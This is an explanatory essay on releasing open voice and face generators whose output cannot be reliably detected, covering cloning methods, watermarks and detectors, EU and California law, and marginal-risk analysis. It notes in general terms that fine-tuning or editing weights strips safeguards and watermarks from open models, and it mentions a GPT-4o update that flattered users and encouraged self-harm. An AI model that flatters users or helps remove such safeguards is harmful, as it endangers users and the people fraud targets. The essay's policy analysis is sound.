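# Should open generative models be released when their output cannot be reliably detected?

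## Open generators, detectors and the choice to release

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, sound or video resembling its training data. Training sets the values of millions or billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests, which makes the model a closed service. Others release open-weight models, or open models for short, by putting the weights online for anyone to download, run and alter.

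Some of these models imitate real people. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) defines a deepfake as media that AI materially helped to produce and that is plausible enough to give a false impression of who did what, when or where. Deepfakes can be used in films and jokes, but also in impersonation fraud, in which a criminal takes money or access by posing as someone the victim trusts. Researchers and companies build detectors, programs that predict from the content alone whether a machine generated it, but detectors often fail on the newest generators. A developer with a finished voice or face model may therefore have to decide whether to publish it when nobody can reliably recognise its output.

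### How a model copies a voice or a face

Many speech generators work on compressed sound, including ZONOS3-Mini, an open voice model that the San Francisco company Zyphra released in November 2026. The model's compression program, or codec, cuts each second of speech into 15 frames and describes every frame with ten codes, each picked from a list of 4,096. The generator takes a text and a description of a voice and predicts the codes for the new speech step by step. The codec then turns those codes into sound.

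*ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to supply a voice from a short sample. A separate network can reduce the sample to an "embedding", a set of 192 numbers that is similar for recordings of the same speaker and different for recordings of different speakers. Alternatively, the sample's own codes can go before the text, and the generator then reproduces the speaker's rhythm and the recording conditions along with the voice. Engineers call this zero-shot cloning because neither method needs extra training on the person whose voice the user wants. Zyphra trained the model on 6.1 million hours of speech, and in nine out of ten examples the passage to predict came with another clip of the same speaker, so the model had already been trained to continue in a given voice.

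A few seconds of audio are enough to clone a voice. The sample code on Zyphra's download page, *ZONOS3-Mini*, loads a clip of five to ten seconds. Willison, in *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced*, quotes a figure of three seconds from the developers of Qwen3-TTS, another open family of voice models.

To swap a face in a video, software first finds the face in each frame, marks points such as the eyes and mouth, and rotates and crops the face to a standard position. A generator then draws a face with one person's identity and the other person's pose and lighting. Finally, the software blends the new face into the frame, matches the colours and compresses the video again. Related methods keep the person's identity. Reenactment changes their expressions to match someone else's performance, and lip-sync editing redraws mainly the mouth to fit new audio.

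The generator may be a generative adversarial network or a diffusion model. In a generative adversarial network, one network makes faces while another learns to distinguish them from photographs, and both improve through this competition. A diffusion model starts from noise and gradually removes it until a picture remains. With either type, the process can leave traces. Gazis and colleagues mention warped geometry, visible boundaries around the blended region, and faces whose shape or lighting changes from one frame to the next. The final clean-up hides many of these traces but can introduce fainter ones, such as abnormal compression patterns.

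### What changes when the weights are public

ZONOS3-Mini has 886 million parameters, which is small for a current model, and compressed versions take up between 0.66 and 1.03 gigabytes. It runs in a web browser. On a Pixel 9 phone it generates speech in real time, with the first sound after less than 0.8 seconds. Zyphra's page lists 43 languages and the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. The company also published the code for running and training the model. The technical report does not mention a watermark, a detector or misuse.

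The copies are good, at least by automatic measures. Clark and colleagues compared ZONOS3-Mini with closed services in four languages, using a speaker-recognition program that rates how alike two voices are from 0 to 100. On clean recordings it scored 83.1, against 85.0 for Cartesia Sonic 3.6 and 82.9 for ElevenLabs v4. When the voice sample came from everyday recordings, its speech was harder to understand than that of ElevenLabs, with a word error rate of 5.0% against 3.0%.

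Averaged over all 55 language sets in the test, the clones scored 81.2 for likeness to the sample, while a second genuine recording of the same person scored 73.8. Part of that gap arose because Zyphra had tuned the model against the same scoring program, but the clones already scored 79.8 before that tuning. On everyday recordings, the real speakers scored slightly higher than the clones, 79.3 to 77.3. These scores don't measure whether a human listener, or a detector looking for signs of synthesis, would accept the clone. They do suggest that checking only whether a voice sounds like the customer's offers weak protection.

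The developer of a closed service can identify its customers, watch for misuse and cut off access. Once a model is released openly, it may run on a private phone, where by default the developer sees nothing. However, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that many users run open models on commercial hosting services, which know which models they serve, so developers could arrange some monitoring with those hosts. This would not help with a model that runs in a browser.

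Users can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of new examples. This can be cheap. Zyphra's researchers gave ZONOS3-Mini foreign accents with add-ons of 8.9 million parameters each, about 1% of the model's size, though at full strength the add-ons made the speech noticeably less intelligible. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make the process laborious. Filters outside the weights are even easier to remove, because the user can switch them off. Closed models have similar weaknesses, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates safeguards as much easier to remove from open ones.

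A developer can stop offering an open model for download, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. Casper and colleagues contrast two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it is an open model with more than three million downloads a month.

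These same properties are why people want open models. A hospital or a bank can run one without sending confidential data to an outside company. Researchers can inspect the weights and repeat an experiment years later, even if the provider has retired the model. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that open models spread decision-making power, whereas the provider of a closed model alone determines what it will and will not do. Some benefits are smaller. Iodice (2026), in *Edge AI in wonderland*, describes beginning a talk in Shenzhen in Mandarin, in the speaker's own voice, with an open Qwen3-TTS model running on an Android phone.

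### Two routes to detectability

Detectability means how reliably someone can recognise a model's output as generated. There are two ways to get it, and they fail differently.

A detector learns statistical differences between genuine and generated content from examples of both, then scores new recordings or images. In principle, it works on any generator's output without the cooperation of the generator's developer or the person who made the content. But it depends on traces that a better generator may not leave and that compression or re-recording may blur.

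The other approach is for the maker to mark the content deliberately. A watermark is a hidden signal inside the content, such as a slight pattern in the sound, that a matching tool can recognise. Signed metadata is a tamper-evident record of origin attached to the file. It can carry much more information than a watermark, but it is lost when someone removes it from the file or plays the sound aloud and records it again. It also cannot help a person who hears a cloned voice over an ordinary telephone line, because the call transmits only the sound.

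Marks can be more dependable than detectors where they are present, but the absence of a mark proves very little, because the content may be genuine or may come from a model whose maker never added one. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* adds that each developer can build a tool only for its own watermark, so anyone checking a suspicious recording needs access to many tools or some shared service. It suggests aiming only to make evasion hard enough that most AI-generated content remains identifiable, and expecting little of watermarks in high-stakes settings.

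Watermarking is harder with open models. A closed service can add a watermark on its own servers after generation, where customers can't interfere. Someone running an open model on their own computer can delete the code that adds the watermark. Developers can try to build the watermark into the weights instead, but according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), users can remove or circumvent it by fine-tuning the model, editing the weights or changing how the model runs.

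### How to read a detector's results

A detector usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Suppose a detector scores eight recordings from 0 to 1. The four generated ones get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the four genuine ones get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector catches three of the four generated recordings, so its true positive rate is 75%. It also flags one of the four genuine recordings, so its false positive rate is 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 eliminates the false alarm, but the detector then misses half of the generated recordings.

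Each threshold gives a different pair of rates, so researchers often combine them into a single figure, the AUC ("area under the curve", where the curve plots true positive rate against false positive rate). The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen generated item scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. In the example, there are 16 ways to pair a generated recording with a genuine one, and the generated recording scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has an AUC of 0.5.

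A detector with a high AUC can still be useless as an alarm. If a new generator lowers the scores of all generated items, the detector may still rank them above genuine ones while the old threshold misses most of them. The rarity of generated items matters even more. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 calls, ten of which use a cloned voice, and its detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It will catch nine of the clones but also flag about 100 honest customers, so only one alarm in twelve will be correct. Whether that is reliable enough depends on what the bank does after an alarm, since freezing an account inconveniences an honest customer much more than asking a second security question.

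### What a developer can choose, and who else decides

Release is not a simple matter of open or closed. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts systems into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. For the developer of a voice or face model the practical options are roughly these:

- Withhold the model. Google did so at first with its image generator Imagen, which it announced without giving outsiders access.
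- Offer it as a service. Google's Gemini 3.8 speech models clone a voice from 30 seconds of audio after a consent check, as Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*, reports. Developers can also move in this direction over time. The AI company Mistral offered earlier versions of its Voxtral voice model for download but kept Voxtral 3 on its own servers, according to Bartlett (2026), in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*.
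- Release it to vetted users. If they receive the weights themselves, any one of them can pass the files on. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's language model LLaMA 1, released in 2023, as proof that such restrictions are hard to enforce. Solaiman still sees some value in them as a barrier.
- Release it without some features. A developer could publish a speech generator with a fixed set of voices and keep back the network that turns a sample into an embedding, though a skilled user might restore the missing function. A milder variant attaches conditions: the start-up Gradium did this for voice cloning with its on-device speech model, as Dario C. (2026), in *Phonon*, notes.
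- Release it fully, as Zyphra did with the weights and code of ZONOS3-Mini. Solaiman reserves "fully open" for systems whose training data are available too, and by that standard ZONOS3-Mini, which Zyphra trained partly on private recordings, is merely downloadable.

Hosting platforms and lawmakers also influence the release of open models. Most users find these models through platforms such as Hugging Face, which offer weights and code for download. A platform can refuse or remove a model, which makes it harder to find, but users can still share existing copies directly with one another. Lawmakers can put duties on the developer, the platform that spreads the content, or both. The European Union has done some of each, with transparency rules for certain synthetic content in its AI Act and risk-management duties for online platforms in its Digital Services Act.

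Views differ on whether a developer should publish an open generator if nobody can reliably detect its output. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*, would make a reliable detection mechanism a condition of public release. Others, drawing on the marginal risk framework of Kapoor and colleagues, would hold a model back only if it adds measurable harm beyond what closed services and older methods already make possible. Supporters of staged release would release the model in steps, by size, feature or audience, and watch for misuse before each new step.

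## The view that reliable detection should be a condition of release, and the laws that adopt part of it

### The proposal of 2023

The proposal to tie release to detection comes from researchers who worked through the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum of experts. In *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) asked lawmakers to place two duties on anyone who develops a new state-of-the-art foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks. Before release, the developer would have to demonstrate a tool that reliably distinguishes the model's output from other content. From the day of release, the developer would have to offer that tool to the public for free, so that anyone could check whether the model had produced all or part of an item. Stuart Russell and Yoshua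 Bengio, two of the field's best-known researchers, were co-authors. Members of the group repeated the argument in a journal article later that year.

Their first reason is that some people need to know where content came from. A teacher wants to know whether a student wrote an essay, a social media company wants to stop large disinformation campaigns, and the police need ways to counter spoofing and phishing. Developers would benefit from detection too, because a model can deteriorate if its training data contain too much output from earlier models. The group also argues more generally that people have a right to know whether a person or a machine produced what they are reading. They support laws that make users label generated content, but anyone can copy the content without the label, so readers need their own detection tool.

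Knott and colleagues cite the precedent of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019 after testing how well people and trained classifiers could recognise its output. People did badly, while the classifiers reached about 95% accuracy on texts of around 200 words, but only 74% in the worst case, when someone had adapted the full model to a particular subject. The precedent is fairly weak because OpenAI never stated that it would release GPT-2 only if detection worked, its researchers were unsure whether detection would remain feasible, and the company did not repeat the procedure for GPT-3 and later models.

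The developer could choose the detection method. It might watermark the output, look for statistical features that distinguish generated text from human writing, or join other companies in tracking where content came from. It could instead keep a private log of everything the model generates and compare suspicious items with the log, much as plagiarism software compares an essay with a database. Knott and colleagues thought the log would withstand attacks better than the alternatives, especially paraphrasing meant to disguise a text.

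The developer of an open model cannot keep such a log, because it never sees what people generate on their own computers. It has to rely on a watermark or a detector instead, so only closed services can use the method that the group considered most robust.

The group left several details to lawmakers. They didn't set a maximum error rate because they expected the achievable rate to change as evasion methods improve. They asked only that developers test the tool on content it had not seen in training, and that it work "in the current adversarial context", meaning against the evasion methods people are using now.

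The two proposals also differ in scope. The Global Partnership report would cover only state-of-the-art models. The journal article would cover any foundation model intended for public use, and it suggests judging models by how realistic their output is, since developers can now distil small models from large ones. A rule limited to the most advanced general-purpose systems would probably miss a small, specialised voice-cloning model like ZONOS3-Mini, which a rule based on realism would be more likely to include.

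### Is the developer best placed to build the tool?

The strongest reason for giving this duty to developers is that only they can change a generator before anyone else has a copy. In their journal article, Knott and colleagues predict that detectors working from the content alone will get worse as generators improve, and conclude that a reliable tool needs a generator designed to support detection. If they are right, only developers can make reliable detection possible. Companies now compete to make more convincing output, and Knott and colleagues also hope that a release condition would make them compete to build better detection as well.

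The argument is much stronger for watermarks than for detectors. Once a model's weights are public, any university or security company can generate as many samples as it likes and train a detector on them. An outside team also has less reason to exaggerate its results. A developer whose release depends on its detection tool passing a test has an incentive to choose an easy one, so the condition would need independent testing or at least a common benchmark.

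Another difficulty with giving every developer its own tool is that anyone checking a recording of unknown origin would have to run many tools, and their false positives would add up. Suppose a service runs 50 tools, each with a false positive rate of 1%, and their errors are independent. A genuine recording passes all 50 with probability 0.99^50, or about 0.6, so the service wrongly flags about 40% of genuine recordings. If each tool has a false positive rate of 0.1%, the service still flags about 5%.

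The journal article predicts that people will need a combined detection service and suggests limiting it to the most popular generators, since a few systems are likely to dominate the market. That would be good enough for much of the content people see online, but less useful against a fraudster, who can choose an unpopular model because no one checks for it.

A developer may also go out of business, or lose interest in a model that thousands of people still use. Other people may have fine-tuned the model, and the original detection tool may not recognise the output of their versions. The developer of a closed service is the right party to provide detection, because it controls every output and can update the generator and the tool together. For open models, the argument supports a more modest requirement that the developer release the model with a working watermark switched on, publish the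 matching detection tool and supply samples to people who build detectors.

### Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act

The European Union has come closest to adopting the proposal. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a format that software can read, and to make sure that others can detect it as generated or manipulated. A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, even if the system is free. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a provider who marks the output but offers no means of reading the marks has not complied.

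The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, but a system released in September or October had to comply immediately. Providers do not have to mark content that their systems generated before 2 August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

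This partly resembles a condition of release, since the provider must meet the requirements by the time the system goes on the market. But no authority has to approve the detection tool first. National regulators and the EU's AI Office check compliance afterwards, on their own initiative or after a complaint.

A larger difference is that Knott and colleagues would stop a developer from releasing a model when reliable detection is impossible. Article 50(2) requires solutions that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art. The European Commission explains that a provider need not use a method that nobody has yet developed or brought to market. If the best available watermark for some type of content is poor, the provider must use it but may still sell the system. The law therefore requires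 developers to make a reasonable effort at detectability but does not make detectability a condition of release.

The timing of the information also limits what the law can do about fraud. Article 50(5) requires people to receive the information by the time they are first exposed to the content. For marked content, the Commission interprets this as the moment when someone opens the detection tool to check an item. A person who gets a call in a relative's cloned voice and suspects nothing won't open the tool, so they won't receive the information. The tool could still help a bank that checks calls automatically, or an investigator who examines the recording later, if the caller's software added a mark and the mark survived the phone line.

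The guidelines do not bind the courts. In July 2026 the European Commission approved their content but postponed formal adoption until translations were ready, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). By 5 November, the page for its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered them in more than twenty languages.

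### From built-in marks to encouragement

Article 50(2) does not name a technique, so the EU appointed independent experts to write a code of practice that companies can sign to show how they comply. Dino Pedreschi, who had co-led the Global Partnership proposal, was a vice-chair of the working group on marking and detection. The group's first draft, published on 17 December 2025, was close to that proposal on open models. According to the law firm Cooley's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released* (2025), the group asked developers of open-weight models to encode marks in the weights during training, which would leave users no separate watermarking step to delete.

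Slaughter and May's *Is it all becoming clear* notes that the first draft also required signatories who provided generative models to mark the models' output before putting the models on the market, although the AI Act places its duties on providers of finished systems. Cooley adds that detection tools from providers of general-purpose models were supposed to recognise unmarked generated content as well as the developer's own marks.

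In *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (March 2026), Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues relaxed these demands, explaining that they had made the elements that went beyond the AI Act voluntary. The draft only encouraged model developers to add marks at the model level. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, objected in its *Input to the Second Draft of the First Code of Practice* (2026) and urged the drafters to keep the measure on structural marking for open-weight models.

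The final code, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 June 2026 and kept the voluntary approach. It uses "will" for measures that bind signatories and "encouraged" for optional ones. Providers of systems will mark most audio, images and video with at least signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. They will also provide a free tool for reading those marks and test whether the marks survive compression, cropping, deliberate attacks, and being played aloud and re-recorded. Developers of models are only encouraged to build in a watermark and supply a matching tool before the model goes on the market.

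The code makes further allowances for open and local use. Signatories will normally prohibit users from removing metadata marks, but for open-source systems and models they need only mention in the documentation that leaving the marks in place is best practice. They will keep the keys for signing metadata secret unless the setting makes this impossible, for example when the system runs on the user's own device. This exception is hard to avoid, because a user may be able to extract a key stored on their computer and sign whatever they like, which makes the signature weak evidence of where a file came from.

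Detectors that work without marks are optional too. Bontcheva and colleagues judged that this technology, which they call forensic detection, was not mature enough to meet the AI Act's quality requirements. Signatories who offer such a detector may restrict its results to verified experts such as journalists, researchers and the police. Knott and colleagues had originally proposed a tool that would let ordinary people check any content, but the code's drafters, who included one of the proposal's leaders, decided that the public could rely on such a tool only when the content carries a mark.

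The code does not give a numerical standard of reliability either. Signatories will demonstrate "low error rates" on varied samples, and until recognised benchmarks exist they may use internal tests, which regulators can review. This suits companies that want to avoid a demanding standard, but a fixed number could also have been arbitrary, because a false positive rate that is acceptable in a tool for labelling holiday pictures might be far too high in one used to accuse people of fraud.

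Signing the code is voluntary, and companies can comply with the AI Act in other ways, but the code still matters to those that want to avoid disputes with regulators. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate on 8 and 9 July 2026. Regulators will concentrate on whether signatories keep their commitments, while providers that don't sign can expect more questions about how they comply.

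### How EU law treats an open model

The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its rules, but not from Article 50. An open-source image generator that people can use as a finished product must therefore mark its output like any other. The final guidelines distinguish such systems from open-source components, including models, that are not themselves AI systems. The European Commission says providers of components have no duties under Article 50, though it encourages them to add marks where this is feasible and proportionate. Reed Smith notes that this distinction is sharper than in the draft.

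The legal treatment of an open voice model depends on how its developer packages it. Bare weights look like a component, while a website that reads visitors' text aloud in a cloned voice is a system. A release like ZONOS3-Mini, which includes both weights and the code to run them, is harder to classify because a user needs little else to generate speech. If regulators treat such a package as a component, developers can avoid the marking duty by leaving the final setup to the user.

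The distinction causes fewer problems in ordinary commerce. A company that builds a voice app on someone else's open model is the provider of that app and must mark the app's output. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) warns that such companies will often need technical help from the model's developer. With an open model, they may have no contract entitling them to this help, but they control the software around the model, so they can add a watermark after the model generates the audio. A company also becomes a provider if it modifies an existing system, for example by training it on new data, and puts it into service under its own name.

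The gap appears when there is no such company. Suppose a developer uploads the bare weights of a voice model, and someone downloads them and clones a neighbour's voice:

- The developer has published a component, so Article 50(2) does not apply.
- The hosting platform neither developed the model nor used it, so Article 50 gives it no duty to mark anything.
- The person who made the clone has no duty to label it if the use is purely personal. The European Commission gives sharing deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity as an example of such use.
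- If that person regularly makes money from the clones, the use is professional, and Article 50(4) requires a label. A criminal will not add one.

Other laws, such as those against fraud, still apply to what the person does with the clone. But the only person in this chain who may have to make the recording detectable is the one who makes the clone, and only if they are a professional, who may ignore the law. The EU has in effect put the duty on whoever turns a model into a product, but people can use an open model without anyone doing that.

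The Commission does not count a social network as a deployer, the Act's term for a professional user, if it only distributes content that others generated, but it encourages such platforms to preserve marks. The largest platforms also have risk-management duties under the Digital Services Act. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* asks whether the platform that carried a harmful deepfake or the provider whose marking failed should be liable for it. When a model is released only as weights, there may be no provider to blame, which could increase the pressure on platforms.

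### California's duty on hosting platforms

California has tried to close this gap with a duty on hosting platforms. Its AI Transparency Act, SB 942 of 2024, originally covered only developers whose generative system is publicly accessible in the state and has more than one million monthly visitors or users. These developers must provide a free tool for checking whether their system created or altered an image, video or audio recording. Where feasible and reasonable, they must also embed a hidden disclosure in that content giving the developer's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Neither requirement covers text.

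AB 853, which became law in October 2025, postponed the start of SB 942 from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for other businesses. From 1 January 2027, a platform that offers the weights or source code of generative systems for download may not knowingly offer one that does not place the required disclosures in its output. California treats downloadable weights as part of a generative system for this purpose, whereas the EU guidelines treat a model on its own as a component.

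It is unclear whether the rule for platforms covers models from small developers. A narrow reading excludes them because the law requires disclosures only from developers with more than a million monthly users, so a platform would not break the rule by hosting a less popular model that lacks them. A broad reading includes them because the threshold determines only which developers have duties of their own. On this reading, the rule for platforms applies to generative systems in general, and the section on disclosures describes what those systems must be able to do.

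The broad reading fits the apparent purpose of the rule better. A duty limited to models from large developers would add little, since those developers must already place the disclosures themselves. It would also miss many of the models that worry people most, because a voice model with fewer than a million users can still be useful to criminals. But the narrow reading would spare platforms from investigating every small research project they host, and a court might hesitate to read such a large burden into a sentence that doesn't mention it.

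Counting an open model's users is also difficult. The developer of a closed service knows roughly how many people use it each month, while the developer of an open model may see only how often people download it from one platform. A single download can serve one person or a whole company, and copies on other sites or private computers may not be counted, so a developer could have a million users without knowing it.

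The word "knowingly" limits the duty further. A platform would find it hard to claim it didn't know that a model adds no watermark if the model's own documentation told it so. If the documentation doesn't mention watermarking, as with the technical report for ZONOS3-Mini, the platform may not know either way, and it could prefer not to find out. A simple remedy would be to require developers to answer a question about disclosures when they upload a model. Some would answer falsely, but the platform would have an answer to check and a reason to remove the model if it was false.

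A platform can control only the version of a model it offers. It complies if the model comes with code that adds the disclosures, although a user can delete that code after downloading it. To address this, SB 942 requires a developer that licenses its system to others to bind them by contract to preserve the system's ability to add disclosures. The developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed that ability. These requirements are difficult to reconcile with ordinary open-source licences. Apache 2.0, the licence for ZONOS3-Mini, permits modification and grants copyright permission irrevocably. A developer above the threshold might therefore have to choose a more restrictive licence, while a note in the documentation would be enough under the EU code.

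The table shows where the proposal and the two laws put the duty when a model is open.

| | Knott and colleagues | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who publishes only the weights | Must demonstrate a tool before release | Encouraged to add marks | Must add disclosures and offer a tool if the system has over one million monthly users |
| Company that builds a product on the model | Can rely on the original developer's tool | Must mark the output and offer a tool | Same duties if its own system has over one million monthly users |
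| Hosting platform | Left for discussion | No marking duty | From 2027, may not knowingly offer systems without the disclosures |
| Person who generates the content | No new duty | Must label deepfakes if the use is professional | No general duty to label |

### Objections to the rule

One objection is that a national or regional rule cannot control foreign developers. The AI Act applies to providers outside the EU if they place a system on the EU market or if the system's output is used there. Under the European Commission's final guidelines, however, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU should not by itself bring a foreign provider under the Act if the provider has not offered its system there. Even where the Act applies, regulators may struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no office, customers or assets in Europe.

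Knott and colleagues reply that countries could agree on a common rule, and point to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the widespread ban on human cloning. They admit that these technologies differ from AI in many ways. One especially important difference is that nuclear safeguards work partly because inspectors can visit a limited number of facilities and account for scarce material, while model weights can be copied anywhere in minutes. The paper's evidence that governments already share some goals is more encouraging. China, for example, adopted rules in 2022 that require providers of synthetic-media services to mark what they produce. A common duty for large companies therefore seems possible, even if it would not reach everyone who publishes a model.

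Cost is a more serious problem for small developers. A university group that trains a voice model may not be able to afford to build a good watermark, test it against attacks and run a public checking service for years. The journal article suggests that small developers could use open-source tools and that governments could fund detection research. The EU offers small developers some relief through lower maximum fines and simpler procedures. Under its code, providers with fewer than one million monthly users may charge heavy users of an expensive checking service, though regulators, journalists, researchers and the police always have free access. But the Commission judges technical feasibility without regard to a provider's resources, so a small company cannot claim that a standard method is infeasible merely because it lacks engineers.

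California's threshold protects small developers more simply, at least if the narrow reading of AB 853 is correct. But a developer's size is a poor guide to how much harm its model could do. A small company can release a model that clones voices as well as much larger closed services do, and a few hundred criminals could use it to cause serious losses without noticeably raising its user count. Shared watermarking software would be better than an exemption because it would make compliance cheaper while still covering the models that need marks.

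The hardest objection to answer is that only honest people would obey the rule. Suppose that 90% of cloned recordings carry a mark, but criminals deliberately use software that doesn't add one. A tool for reading the marks would detect nine out of ten clones but none of those used for fraud. It might make fraud easier if a bank began to treat unmarked voices as genuine.

Knott and colleagues accept that some developers will ignore the law, but argue that any model with many users will attract regulators' attention. In their journal article, they add that most open models are modifications of a few well-known ones. If the original developers comply, and their licences require others to do the same, the marks could spread to many later versions. They also propose obfuscating the watermarking code to make it harder to remove. All this would help against people who use whatever software is easiest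 to find and never change the settings, who may account for a good deal of casual abuse. It would not stop a skilled user who wants to avoid detection, and Knott and colleagues say in the same article that hostile states and similar actors will not comply.

How much this objection matters depends on the purpose of the rule. A rule that only cooperative developers follow can still be worthwhile if it is meant to help people recognise most of the generated images and recordings they see, since most generated content comes from people with no reason to hide it. But if the aim is to prevent impersonation fraud, the rule should be judged by whether criminals would lose a tool they could not easily replace, not by the share of content that carries a mark. A strict release condition could keep a useful voice model from patients who have lost their speech while leaving criminals with an older model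 that works almost as well.

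## The view that only added risk should count against release

Supporters of open release would count against it only the harm that publishing a model adds, which Kapoor and colleagues call marginal risk. For example, if criminals already have a voice model that works almost as well as a new one, withholding the new one protects few people.

The harm a model adds can be much smaller than the total harm people do with it. Suppose criminals steal $20 million in a year using a new open voice model, but would have stolen $19 million of it anyway with a closed service, an older model or an ordinary phone call. The new model's marginal risk is then $1 million a year. A regulator who looked only at the $20 million would greatly overestimate what withholding the model could achieve.

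Research on the risks of open models can mislead if it doesn't compare them with what people can already find on the internet. In October 2023, researchers at MIT reported that people could use open language models to find information on making pandemic pathogens, and they recommended what amounted to a ban on open models. They had not checked what the same people could find on the internet. According to Kapoor and colleagues, RAND and OpenAI later made that comparison and found no significant advantage for participants with access to language models. Those results apply only to the models of the time.

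### The six steps

The framework adapts threat modelling, a method security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. Kapoor and colleagues applied all six steps to sexual images that people alter without the consent of the person shown:

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the harm, the people who might cause it and their resources. In this case, individuals or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram make sexual images of public figures or people they know.
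2. Establish the existing risk without open models. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, and users of a Telegram bot built on older face-swapping techniques had made more than 100,000 of them.
3. Examine the existing defences. Social media companies can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once someone shares the result, people with no expertise can use it. Closed services can block such requests, while users of open models easily get around the safeguards. Several incidents had already caused clear harm.
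5. Ask how easily society can defend itself against the new risk. Some of these models run on an iPhone, so stopping their spread is not feasible. Platforms can still remove versions that someone has tailored to make sexual images.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Better safeguards in future models, for example, would not stop people from misusing the models they already have.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk in this case. They also applied the framework to automated searches for software flaws and judged the marginal risk in early 2024 to be low, partly because defenders could use the same tools.

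Detectability is considered only within the third and fifth steps, as one defence among several, and its value depends on the harm. A woman whose classmates share a fake sexual image of her may suffer even if everyone knows it is fake, so a perfect detector would help her only a little. Detection matters much more to investigators of child sexual abuse. Kapoor and colleagues discuss an earlier study's warning that lifelike generated images make it harder for moderators to find pictures of real children who need help. If nobody can tell generated images from real ones, investigators have few other ways to decide which cases are urgent.

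On this view, poor detectability alone is no reason to withhold a model. A rule based only on detectability could block a harmless generator of rain sounds while allowing an image model whose output humiliates people even though it carries a perfect watermark.

### Why the verdicts on voice scams and intimate images differ

Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues were much less certain about voice-cloning scams. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), they acknowledged that criminals had used cloned voices to pose as friends or relatives and persuade people to send money. But they found it unclear whether these scams were more effective or easier to scale than traditional ones, tens of thousands of which Americans already reported to the Federal Trade Commission each year.

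In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to assess earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. The voice-cloning study, by Ovadya and Whittlestone in 2019, described the threat and its own assumptions clearly. But it made little direct comparison with closed models or other technologies, so it could not show how much risk openness added. Kapoor and colleagues did not carry out their own six-step analysis of voice scams. Their work therefore leaves the added risk unknown, and supporters of open release cannot cite it as evidence that the risk is low.

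Intimate images and voice fraud differ in the evidence and in what people could do without open models. By early 2024, there were documented incidents of people using open models to make intimate images, but nobody had shown that open voice models increased total losses from fraud. Making a realistic fake image of a particular person used to take considerable skill and time, while a good liar could already deceive people over the phone.

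Closed services also protect better against sexual images than against voice-cloning scams. A provider can recognise many requests for sexual images from the prompt or the picture, but a request to read "I've lost my phone, please call me on this number" in a cloned voice looks innocent. Bommasani and colleagues still saw some deterrent in closed voice services, because customers may have to pay by credit card and the provider can trace a recording to the account that made it.

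Finally, a fraudster still has to get the money after making the recording. This gives a bank or a suspicious relative another chance to intervene, whereas an intimate image can do harm as soon as someone shares it.

### How the US government has treated open models

The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted the same definition of marginal risk in its 2024 report on open models. In the chapter *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, the agency found that open models increased the risk from sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, compared with both closed models and older technology. One reason was that the volume of images people could make might overwhelm platforms' safety teams and the police.

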